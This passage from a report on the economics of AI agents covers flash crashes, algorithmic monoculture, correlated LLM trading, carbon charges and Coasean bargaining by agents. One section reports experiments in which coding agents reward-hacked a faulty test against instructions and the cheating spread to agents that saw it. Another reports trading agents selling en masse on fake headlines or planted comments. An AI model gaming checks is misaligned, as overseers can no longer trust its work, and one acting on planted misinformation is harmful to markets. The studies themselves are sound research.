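The total is highest when half the users have the best model. But everyone will choose it because each user gains $1, even though the last one to join adds about $2 of harm. Participant surplus is highest in the bottom row, where the harm cancels the entire gain.

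### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known case of trading programs reinforcing one another is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Staff of the two US regulators that investigated it, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that prices fell more than 5% within minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the regulators' final report on what happened.

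At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, at first bought some of the contracts and then began trading them with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program could sell faster.

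By 2:45:28, the number of waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on behalf of the exchange that the price had just dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to where they had started.

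High-frequency traders did not start the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted. The 16 accounts traded during the crash much as they had on the three days before, so a strategy that looked harmless on ordinary days gave little protection against a very large order. They also sold about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, as the price fell further. An earlier version of the paper concluded that their responses had made the market more volatile.

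Researchers still disagree about the fund's role. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately against waiting bids, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its sell orders were market orders, which execute that way. In 2015 US prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but it is unclear how much his orders contributed to the crash.

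Small investors bore some of the losses. Many had left stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls below a set level. These orders reached the market when almost nobody was buying. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their level a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but someone who had sold at half the usual price fell short of the 60% cutoff, so that sale stood.

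People who owned no shares probably lost little, because prices recovered within the hour. A longer crash could hurt them by cutting off credit to their employers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a crash in an agent market could spill over into the ordinary economy if the two are closely connected.

### When a more accurate algorithm lowers welfare

Similar decisions can do harm even without a crisis. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it.

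Suppose two firms are hiring, and one applicant would be worth $100 more to either firm than any other applicant. A human recruiter recognises her value 60% of the time and otherwise ranks her near the bottom, while an algorithm recognises it 80% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, neither hires her when it misses her, which happens 20% of the time. If each firm instead uses its own recruiter and the two judge independently, both miss her only 16% of the time.

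| Who ranks the applicants | Chance that either firm hires her | Expected gain to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter at each firm | 84% | $42 and $42 |
| The algorithm at both | 80% | $40 and $40 |
| The algorithm at one, a recruiter at the other | 92% | $56 and $36 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. It gains $56 instead of $42 if the rival has a recruiter, and $40 instead of $36 if the rival has the algorithm. So both adopt it and end up worse off than if neither had.

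Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's top choice must still be better, on average, than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt and that lowers their combined gain. In this example, only algorithms with an accuracy between 75% and 84% have this effect. An algorithm that was right 90% of the time would leave both firms better off than two recruiters would.

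*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the welfare loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. This is some reassurance about hiring, but little about markets where one agent's sale makes the next more likely. Kleinberg and Raghavan's measure of welfare also counts only employers' gains, so it leaves out an applicant whom every employer rejects because they all use the same algorithm.

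### Do language models trade alike?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios each. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what remained. The more capable two models were, the more closely these remainders matched. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over more and more models would reduce the variance only from 0.021 to about 0.010, because averaging does not remove the part the models share.

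The link with capability is less certain than it appears from the statistics. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent. Some of what remained may be a sensible response to price trends or analysts' views, which the scenarios also varied.

Similarity among the models helped when they had good information. In a simulated market run by Ross and colleagues, prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With language models making all the trades, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test measured whether they followed instructions as well as how they judged the value.

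Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three models no such instruction, only a false headline that regulators were investigating a company's accounts. Each model held 300 shares. Two sold every time and the third sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding. Wang and Saxena then put agents that behaved this way into a simulated market and counted any fall of 5% or more as a flash crash. The headline by itself lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents based on the model DeepSeek, it caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. This rose to 92% with 200 agents, which together held only about $6 million of stock, and 100% with 300 or more.

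The simulated stock was thinly traded, and it would take many more agents to crash a larger market. That many may already exist, since Wang and Saxena cite a report from the broker Robinhood that AI agents trade in more than 150,000 accounts. But different models do not always react the same way. After a fake tweet about the drug company Eli Lilly, Gemini sold in 97% of cases, DeepSeek in 25% and GPT-5.6 Luna in none. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) also found large differences between model families, and the markets it studied settled on a competitive price less well than human markets do.

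### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents can also become alike by reading one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only code written to trick it could pass. The instructions forbade such tricks. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

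Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw these cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, still cheated. They may have learned the method from the code even when it was labeled as having failed. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't.

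Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour, compared with 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the rate after three rounds was 12%. In these networks, none of the agents cheated on a second problem.

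Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Nobody has run these experiments with trading agents. If the results carried over and a courier's agent found a way to avoid the noise charge, every agent that saw its records could learn the trick, even after the town had fined the courier. The town would need to fix the loophole quickly, and perhaps hide the records until it had.

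### Charging for a share of a crisis

A charge on the most popular model could correct its users' choice. In the van market, a charge of 0.02 cents for each user the model already has would reach $1 at 5,000 users, and nobody else would gain by switching to it. For banks, Viral Acharya, Lasse Pedersen, Thomas Philippon and Matthew Richardson proposed a charge of this kind in *Measuring Systemic Risk* (2017). It uses the bank's expected shortfall in a crisis:

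expected shortfall = average of (capital the bank needs − capital it has), over cases where the whole banking system is short of capital

Suppose two banks each run short by $4 billion one year in fifty. Alder Bank runs short when all the other banks do, so nobody can rescue it. Birch Bank runs short because of its own mistakes in a normal year, when a healthy competitor can buy it. If each dollar of shortfall in a crisis costs the rest of the economy 50 cents, Alder should pay 2% × $4 billion × 0.5 = $40 million a year, and Birch should pay nothing. (The full proposal adds a charge for the expected cost of government guarantees.)

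A charge on trading agents could be based on how much each is likely to sell in a crash. Suppose a crash comes one year in fifty, an agent would sell $30,000 of stock in it, and each dollar sold does 5 cents of harm to others. The charge would be $30 a year. An agent that waited for a second source before selling would pay much less.

Those sales are hard to estimate. For banks, Acharya and colleagues look at how far each bank's shares fell on the market's worst 5% of days. An agent has no share price, and a model released last month has no record of bad days. Its behaviour may also change with an update or new instructions. A regulator could test models on invented crises, but the result would depend heavily on the crisis chosen. A test based on the Eli Lilly tweet would lead to a high charge for Gemini and none for Luna, although both sold everything after a fake press release about a company's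 earnings.

### Do transaction taxes calm markets?

A tax on every trade is much easier to calculate. It is meant to discourage quick speculative trades, but evidence from financial markets is mixed.

Sweden taxed share trades at 1% from 1984 and 2% from 1986. Steven Umlauf (1993) found that prices did not become less volatile, and that more than half of the trading in the most active Swedish shares moved to London after the increase. Harald Hau (2006) found that pricing rules in Paris that made some shares about 20% more expensive to trade raised those shares' hourly volatility by more than 30%.

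Leonardo Becchetti, Massimo Ferrari and Ugo Trenta (2014) found that a 0.2% French tax introduced in 2012 reduced volatility within the day. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann (2017) studied the same tax and found no improvement in how well the market worked. Yongheng Deng, Xin Liu and Shang-Jin Wei (2018) compared shares that trade in both mainland China and Hong Kong. They found that higher taxes reduced volatility on the mainland, where individuals do most of the trading, and increased it in Hong Kong, where institutions do.

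The effect therefore seems to depend on whose trades the tax discourages. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, a tax that drove away well-informed agents would have made prices less accurate. A small tax also would not prevent a crash like the one Wang and Saxena simulated, because an agent that expects a share to lose a quarter of its value will still pay 0.2% to sell it. The case for micro-taxes on agents' messages is separate because those taxes are meant to reduce congestion.

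### Trading halts and required diversity

A trading halt acts directly on a crash, and the five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging, although prices might have recovered without it. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the pause that US exchanges now use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. It starts only when the price has stayed for 15 seconds at a limit 5% away from its recent average. A faster rule, which froze new orders as soon as the price fell unusually far within a minute, prevented the crashes, as did strict limits on each agent's losses. Both worked without waiting for a language model to respond, which took about four minutes in the trading system that Wang and Saxena timed. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed described a halt of this kind.

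Halts can also cause panic. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the market early on two days. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. Agents that know the rule could do this faster. Another option is to collect orders and match them in batches at set intervals. But this slows the spread of information, and Aldridge reports that smaller Taiwanese shares became easier to trade when the exchange abandoned batch matching in 2020. Batching also would not prevent 300 agents from all selling in the same batch.

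Requiring diversity reduces the similarity directly. In the hiring example, a rule letting only one of the two firms use the algorithm would raise the chance of hiring the best applicant from 80% to 92%. But the alternatives must differ from one another as well as from the market leader. If half the van traders moved to a single rival model whose users were just as alike, total welfare would still be about −$9, because the reduction in harm would only offset the $5,000 of gains those traders gave up.

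Ross and colleagues' results also suggest that buying from different companies is not enough. Using different models does not help either when they all read the same false report. A rule that agents must confirm surprising news with a second source might do more, and would be a smaller sacrifice for users than giving up the best model. For broader protection, Tomašev and colleagues would separate agent markets from ordinary financial systems and have people approve transactions between them. This would contain a crash but also remove much of the speed that makes agents useful.

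### Insurance and unchecked work

Insurance can compensate victims and give companies a reason to be careful, because riskier companies pay higher premiums. It works best when losses are independent. Suppose a courier company's agent makes 10,000 route plans a year, and each has a 1% chance of an error that does $500 of harm to other people. The average cost is $50,000 a year. If errors are independent, the cost will rarely exceed $65,000, so an insurer needs only a small reserve. But suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the model causes this error in every plan. The average is still $50,000, but a bad year costs $5 million. An insurer that covers a hundred such companies that use the same model could owe $500 million at once.

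Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that companies will build up this kind of risk because AI makes work cheaper to do but not much cheaper to check. Computers keep getting cheaper, but checking depends on scarce human time and experience, so companies will use more and more work that nobody has verified. They call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality because the output looks good on every available measure but contains hidden errors.

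Suppose a plan saves the courier company $10, and a person can find any error for $3. Without a check, the company gains $10 and other people lose $5 on average, so total welfare is $5. A check raises total welfare to $7, but the company skips it because its own gain would fall from $10 to $7. If the company had to pay for the harm, it would keep only $5 on average without a check, so it would check. This is why Catalini and colleagues recommend liability that covers rare but very large losses. However, a company that couldn't pay $5 million would still have too little reason to look for a shared flaw, and an insurer can't set a fair premium if nobody knows how often the plans are wrong.

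Using AI to check AI would be much cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it creates false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots. Vaid's reviewer caught all but one of the cheats, which shows that automated checking can work well for a known type of fault. The warning applies more to faults that nobody has thought of, and less where the result is easy to observe, such as whether a parcel arrived.

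Some of the risk could become insurable if people checked a random sample. Checking 500 of the 10,000 plans would cost $1,500 and find about five independent errors, enough for a rough estimate of the premium. It would also expose a flaw already affecting every plan, but not one that appears only under unusual conditions, when all the agents might fail together.

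## Energy use and carbon emissions of agent transactions

The electricity that agents use does a little damage every day because some of it comes from power stations that burn coal and gas. The parties to a trade don't pay for these emissions unless a government charges for them. To set that charge, the government needs an estimate of how much energy a transaction uses.

### Energy per query and per task

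The best-known figures are for chatbots. In 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about what a 10-watt bulb uses in a minute and a half. According to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025), that figure includes idle chips and cooling but not training. OpenAI's chief executive gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain what the figure covered. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

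Agents use far more energy because they call the model many times for each request and re-read their notes each time. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own logs from the coding agent Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts set off about 14,000 model calls. Of all the text processed, 96% was text the agent had already read, and only 0.4% was new writing. He estimated 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh that depends largely on how much energy re-reading takes. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) had estimated 41 Wh for a median Claude Code session, with much lighter use.

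Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, metered a server while an agent worked through 50 programming tasks. Each task used about 830 Wh. Readings from the graphics chips alone would have missed 41–45% of the server's electricity use. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) estimates 50 Wh for an agent task with extended reasoning, but it counts only those chips, so it leaves out the rest of the server's electricity use.

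| What was measured | Energy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt (Google) | 0.24 Wh | Running the model, idle machines, cooling |
| Average ChatGPT query (OpenAI) | 0.34 Wh | Not stated |
| Short chatbot prompt (Ostrovsky) | 0.6 Wh | Running the model, cooling, a share of development |
| Median coding session (Couch) | 41 Wh | Estimated from the amount of text processed |
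| Agent task of four to six calls (IEA) | 50 Wh | Graphics chips only |
| One prompt to a coding agent (The Climate Brink) | 150 Wh | Data-centre electricity, estimated from logs |
| One programming task (Luo and colleagues) | 830 Wh | Whole server, including waits between steps, but not the building's cooling |

The highest figure is probably too high for a commercial service. Luo and colleagues ran one agent at a time, whereas a busy data centre handles many requests together. Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, cite a finding that test setups overstate the energy of real services by 4 to 20 times. Dividing 830 Wh by those factors gives 42 to 208 Wh, which is close to the range of the other agent estimates. (The finding comes from ordinary queries, so this is only a rough check.)

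Total energy use depends on the mean energy per prompt, which can be much higher than the median. If nine prompts use 0.3 Wh each and the tenth uses 30 Wh, the median is 0.3 Wh but the mean is 3.3 Wh. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that a tenth of requests accounted for about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts underestimated the total by a factor of about 3.4.

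None of these figures is for a negotiation. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored. A reasonable guess for a simple deal is 10 Wh, based on thirty short model calls at a third of a watt-hour each.

### The carbon charge on one transaction

The correct charge is the damage from the transaction's emissions:

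carbon charge = energy (kWh) × grid carbon intensity (kg of CO₂ per kWh) × damage ($ per tonne) ÷ 1,000

A transaction that uses 10 Wh on a grid that emits 0.4 kg of CO₂ per kWh emits 4 grams. If each tonne does $200 of damage, which is close to the US government's former estimate, a charge equal to the damage would be $0.0008, or less than a tenth of a cent. A billion such transactions a day would emit 4,000 tonnes and do $800,000 of damage daily, or about $290 million a year.

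The published energy figures give the following results at the US average of 0.341 kg per kWh, which Hausfather used.

| Energy per transaction | Charge on one | CO₂ from a billion a day | Damage per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 Wh | $0.000016 | 82 tonnes | $16,000 |
| 41 Wh | $0.0028 | 14,000 tonnes | $2.8 million |
| 150 Wh | $0.01 | 51,000 tonnes | $10 million |
| 830 Wh | $0.06 | 283,000 tonnes | $57 million |

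The charge should be based on the emissions that extra demand causes, which may differ from the grid's average. Bistline and colleagues note that average carbon intensity varies more than fivefold between US regions, and that nearly three quarters of the planned data-centre capacity with its own power generation would run on natural gas.

A charge this small would rarely stop a deal. The buyer and courier in the first night delivery shared a gain of $2, which is 2,500 times the $0.0008 charge. Even at $1,200 a tonne, near the top of the published estimates, the charge would be half a cent. The total damage therefore depends mostly on how many transactions there are. The IEA points out that agents can run without a person waiting for the answer, so people's screen time no longer limits the number of transactions.

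The same charge is large for a data centre's operator. At 0.4 kg per kWh and $200 a tonne, it is 8 cents per kWh. Ostrovsky describes a 1.7-gigawatt Meta site whose first phase is due to open by early 2028. If the site ran at full power on a grid with those emissions, its operator would owe about $1.2 billion a year. The operator could respond by buying cleaner power or choosing more efficient chips, decisions that no negotiating agent makes. Hausfather estimates that largely clean power would cut his own footprint by about 90%.

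This is a good reason to charge for carbon rather than electricity. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kWh on data centres, and object that it would penalise those that run on clean energy and encourage companies to move. A carbon charge would not penalise clean energy, but it would still encourage companies to move.

### High-frequency negotiation

Volume can also grow within a single deal. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to want their agents to negotiate at ever higher frequency to get better deals. They call this high-frequency negotiation, after the high-frequency trading that played a part in the flash crash. They suggest the extra computing could be seen as effort spent on finding agreement. That is plausible when another round reveals something useful, for example that delivery at noon would suit the buyer just as well. But if the agents have settled everything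 except the price, more rounds only move money from one side to the other.

Suppose a delivery at noon wakes nobody, is worth $8 to the buyer and costs the courier $6. Each round of bargaining uses 10 Wh and costs the side that starts it one cent. Suppose also that each side's share of the $2 gain equals its share of the rounds. With one round each, both sides get $1. If the buyer's agent adds a second round, the buyer gets two thirds of the gain, or $1.33, in return for one more cent. The courier's agent has the same incentive. If x and y are the two sides' rounds, one more round brings the first side about

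2y ÷ (x + y)² dollars

and each side keeps adding rounds until this falls to one cent, which happens at 50 rounds each.

The agents still split the $2 equally, but each side has now spent 50 cents on computing. The 100 rounds use 1 kWh and cause 8 cents of carbon damage, so total welfare is 92 cents. With one round each, welfare would have been $1.98. An operator that measured consumer welfare as value minus price would see no difference, because the price is $7 either way.

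The correct carbon charge would cut the number of rounds only from 50 to about 46 on each side. Most of the waste would remain because most of it is not carbon. A market could instead limit each side to five rounds. Charging 9 cents a round would have the same effect if the market returned the money in a way that didn't depend on the number of rounds. Either rule would raise total welfare to $1.89. But an agent could then spend longer reasoning privately before each offer, and the market can count messages more easily than it can measure the computing behind them.

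Nobody seems to have measured how an agent's share of a deal rises with the number of rounds, so the size of this waste is unknown. The closest evidence is on coding agents. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared ways of organising them and found that more elaborate arrangements generally used more energy but rarely performed better overall.

### Electricity bills near data centres

A tonne of CO₂ does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but other harms fall on people who live near a data centre or share its grid. The data centre can raise or lower their electricity bills. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to run, and customers pay for it in proportion to the electricity they use. Households use a billion kWh a year, and a new data centre is expected to use the same amount.

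| Situation | Yearly grid cost | Electricity sold | Grid cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $100 million | 1 billion kWh | 10 cents |
| The existing grid has room for it | $100 million | 2 billion kWh | 5 cents |
| It needs new lines | $250 million | 2 billion kWh | 12.5 cents |
| It needs new lines but uses half of what it expected | $250 million | 1.5 billion kWh | 16.7 cents |

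In the last two cases, households help pay for lines built for someone else. This is more than a transfer, because the data centre's owner doesn't bear the full cost of the lines and so may ask for too many. Ohio's 85% minimum payment for reserved capacity would lower the last figure to 13.5 cents. Households would break even only if the data centre paid for the new lines itself.

The evidence from real grids is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that average electricity prices tended to be lower in US states where demand had grown. Prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use a large share of the power, often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But developers may have picked places with cheap power and room on the grid, so this doesn't show that the next data centre will lower bills. In the mid-Atlantic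 and Midwest, wholesale prices were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres, while some industry observers blamed the grid operator's forecasts. Faivre and Cen report that a utility in Ohio told households to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

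The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* concludes that growing demand need not raise prices, but that data centres carry a particular risk because they are built faster than power stations and lines, and often reserve more capacity than they use at first. How to divide the cost is a political choice. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In September 2026, the US House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act. NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) reports that the bill would have states' utilities consider making large customers pay for the costs they cause, and adds that it is surprisingly hard to determine how much households pay now. Because utilities would only have to consider such charges, the bill might change little in states that prefer to attract data centres.

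### Water, noise and dirty air

Other local harms depend on the site. If a data centre uses 0.4 litres of cooling water per kWh, a billion transactions a day at 10 Wh each use 4 million litres daily, which matters much more in a dry county than beside a large river. Fans and generators can keep the nearest households awake. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power its Colossus 1 data centre. Ostrovsky reports that University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Kauf (2026) reports in *Key questions on energy and AI* that companies were building 21 large AI data centres in the United States in June 2026, all but two of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

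A uniform charge per transaction can't deal with these harms, because one negotiation could run in Memphis and the next in an empty desert. Noise limits, water prices and charges on turbine exhaust apply at the site. They also give the operator a reason to move work to places where it does less harm.

### Where a cap already covers power stations

The European Union, California and South Korea cap emissions and require power companies to hold permits for theirs. Suppose permits sell for $80 a tonne. When a negotiation causes a gas plant to emit 4 more grams, the plant's owner needs a permit for them, so some other company has to emit 4 grams less and total emissions don't change. The permit adds $0.00032 to the cost of the electricity. It usually adds this much even if the owner got it free, because using it means giving up the chance to sell it.

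A government might add a tax of $120 a tonne on data centres to cover the gap between the $80 permit price and the $200 of damage. If data centres then emit a million tonnes less, a million permits become available to cement works and other companies, and total emissions are still 100 million tonnes. The tax would make matters slightly worse, because data centres would spend up to $200 to avoid a tonne that a cement works could have avoided for $80. If the damage is $200 a tonne, the government should issue fewer permits.

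An added tax reduces emissions in some circumstances. If the permit price has fallen to a floor at which the government buys permits back or withholds them, lower demand reduces the number of permits in use. A government may also find it politically easier to tighten the cap once permits are cheaper. The tax can also apply to generators that the cap doesn't cover. Most US states have no cap on emissions from power stations, so a carbon charge there would be the first price on those emissions. But an operator could avoid a cap or a charge in one state by running its agents in another.

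### Savings and the rebound effect

An agent's purchases usually affect the climate more than the electricity it uses to make them. Suppose one van trip emits 1 kg of CO₂. An agent that gets two neighbours to share a trip then saves 1 kg, the same amount that 250 negotiations using 10 Wh each would emit. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies overcome barriers such as poor data and a lack of skills. The agency expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes of CO₂ that year, which would do $70 billion of damage at $200 a tonne.

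These savings are only potential, and agents may contribute little to them. Ostrovsky notes that many would come from older kinds of machine learning that manage heating or power grids. The IEA also estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which could cancel the savings.

Efficiency can also increase use, which economists call the rebound effect. Google reduced the energy per Gemini prompt 33-fold in the year to May 2025, yet electricity use in AI-focused data centres around the world grew by 50% in 2025. Efficiency may not have caused this growth, since better models would have attracted more users anyway. In the bargaining example, though, halving the energy and cost of each round would save no energy, because each side would respond by going to 100 rounds and the negotiation would still use 1 kWh.

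Deliveries could rebound in the same way. If agents combined parcels so that each one took 20% fewer trips, but cheaper delivery led people to order 30% more parcels, total trips would rise by 4%. A carbon charge on the vans' fuel would discourage the extra trips, whether a person or an agent booked them.

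## Bargaining agents for people who have none

A carbon charge depends on an official estimate of the damage. People who suffer a harm often know more about it than officials do, so another approach is to let them bargain directly with whoever causes it. Economists call this Coasean bargaining. It has usually been too expensive to try with a whole street of people, but AI agents could make it cheap.

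### Coase's cattle

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) objected to asking only how to restrain the person who does harm. Stopping a delivery van harms the courier and the buyer, so the question is which harm is worse.

One of his examples is a rancher whose cattle stray into a neighbour's field. The third steer in the herd destroys $3 of crops a year. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, keeping that steer costs him $3. If he doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of it, and keeping the steer means turning that money down. Either way, the rancher keeps it only if it earns him more than $3, so the law affects who pays but not how many cattle there are.

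According to the Coase theorem, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people reach the efficient outcome whoever holds the right. In the night-delivery example, the buyer and courier gain $2 and the residents lose $5, so the street ends up quiet either way. If the residents have a right to quiet, the courier can't afford to buy it from them. If the courier has a right to drive, the residents pay between $2 and $5 to keep the van away.

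Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic". People have to find one another, explain what they want, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps it. If this takes $1 worth of time for each of ten households, they would spend $10 to gain $3, so they don't bargain, and the van comes if the law allows it. Coase thought that economists overrated regulation, but he accepted that it was particularly likely to help when a harm such as smoke affects many people.

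### Krier's delivery truck

Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal AI agents could remove most of these costs. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a family's agent broadcasts a high price for driving a diesel truck down their street because their child has asthma. The truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route, then either pays the family and their neighbours or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents immediately drop their prices.

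If agents cut the cost of bargaining from $1 to one cent per household, the ten households spend 10 cents to gain $3, and the deal goes ahead. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to do most of the tasks on Coase's list very cheaply. They warn that cheap actions can burden other people, as when AI-written job applications flood employers.

Copyright is a likely early use for bargaining agents. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) counts about 280 deals in which rights holders license content to AI companies. One, with the publisher News Corp, was reportedly worth over $250 million. An illustrator with a few hundred drawings can't pay a lawyer to negotiate with every AI company, but an AI agent could do the negotiating. Jurcys and Fenwick expect these agents to sometimes miscoordinate, clash or collude, so they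 want human institutions to supervise the agents.

Krier's scheme rests on five premises, and the essay offers a remedy for each.

| Premise | Krier's remedy |
|---|---|
| Everyone affected has an agent | Publicly funded agents, vouchers or computing credits, and perhaps a legal "right to an agent" |
| Starting rights are settled | Existing law, which voters can change |
| Bargaining is nearly free | Cheap computing, with agents grouped by neighbourhood or city |
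| People report their losses truthfully | Bargaining clubs, and fees on high claims |
| Somebody enforces the deals | Automatic escrow and reputation systems, backed by courts |

Krier concedes that agents can't decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and that the choice affects more than who gets richer. A poor farmer may sell the right to pollute his land for a low price because he needs cash now. Krier also accepts that some decisions, such as those about a neighbourhood's character, should go to a vote in which everyone counts equally, and that the state still has to define rights, enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic risks outright.

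Who holds the right at the start also affects who can make threats. Coase noticed that a rancher might enlarge his herd just to be paid more to reduce it, but thought this wouldn't change the final outcome. Agents could make such threats with almost no effort, so a courier company with the right to drive at night could threaten residents on every street in town. Giving residents a right to quiet would prevent this, but it would let any one of them hold out for a larger payment.

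### When two people hide what a deal is worth to them

Low computing costs do little to make people report their losses truthfully. Suppose a resident has a right to quiet and a courier wants to buy it for one night. Her loss and his gain are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10, and each person knows only their own figure. Their agents each name a price, and if the courier's is at least as high as the resident's, they trade at the midpoint.

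Suppose that, before any payment, she would lose $5 from a deal and he would gain $7. Her best strategy is to ask for $5.83 rather than $5, because the higher price brings her more if the deal succeeds. His best strategy is to offer $5.50. His offer is below her price, so they make no deal, even though one would have left them $2 better off in total.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) prove in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no other way of bargaining does better on average in this example. Even the best one produces a deal only when his gain exceeds her loss by at least $2.50. About 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the pair loses only 16% of the possible gains. To capture that 16%, an outsider would have to pay an average of $1.67 per negotiation, which is as much as all the possible gains.

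The proof covers every possible form of bargaining, including one in which agents exchange a million messages. Any bargaining process can be replaced by a broker who asks both sides for their true values and then plays their strategies for them. If one side could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game. The proof therefore needs to consider only schemes in which honesty is each side's best choice. A resident who would lose little can claim a larger loss, and a courier who would gain a lot can claim a smaller gain. Each therefore needs some profit as a reward for honesty, and the two rewards can add up to more than the deal is worth. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) describes private information as a fundamental transaction cost. Unlike the costs on Coase's list, it remains even if communication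 is free.

The theorem applies only when there is doubt about whether a deal is worthwhile. If everyone knows that the courier would gain at least $6 and the resident would lose at most $5, a price of $5.50 always works. Even when there is doubt, a fixed price can do fairly well. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In the example above, a fixed price of $5 would capture 75% of the possible gains.

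People in laboratory experiments have the same problem. In *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, McKelvey and Page (2000) found that two-person bargaining was significantly less efficient when values were private, and negotiations often broke down. Agents that leak their principals' limits, as many did in Liu's tests, might reach more deals, but their principals would get worse prices.

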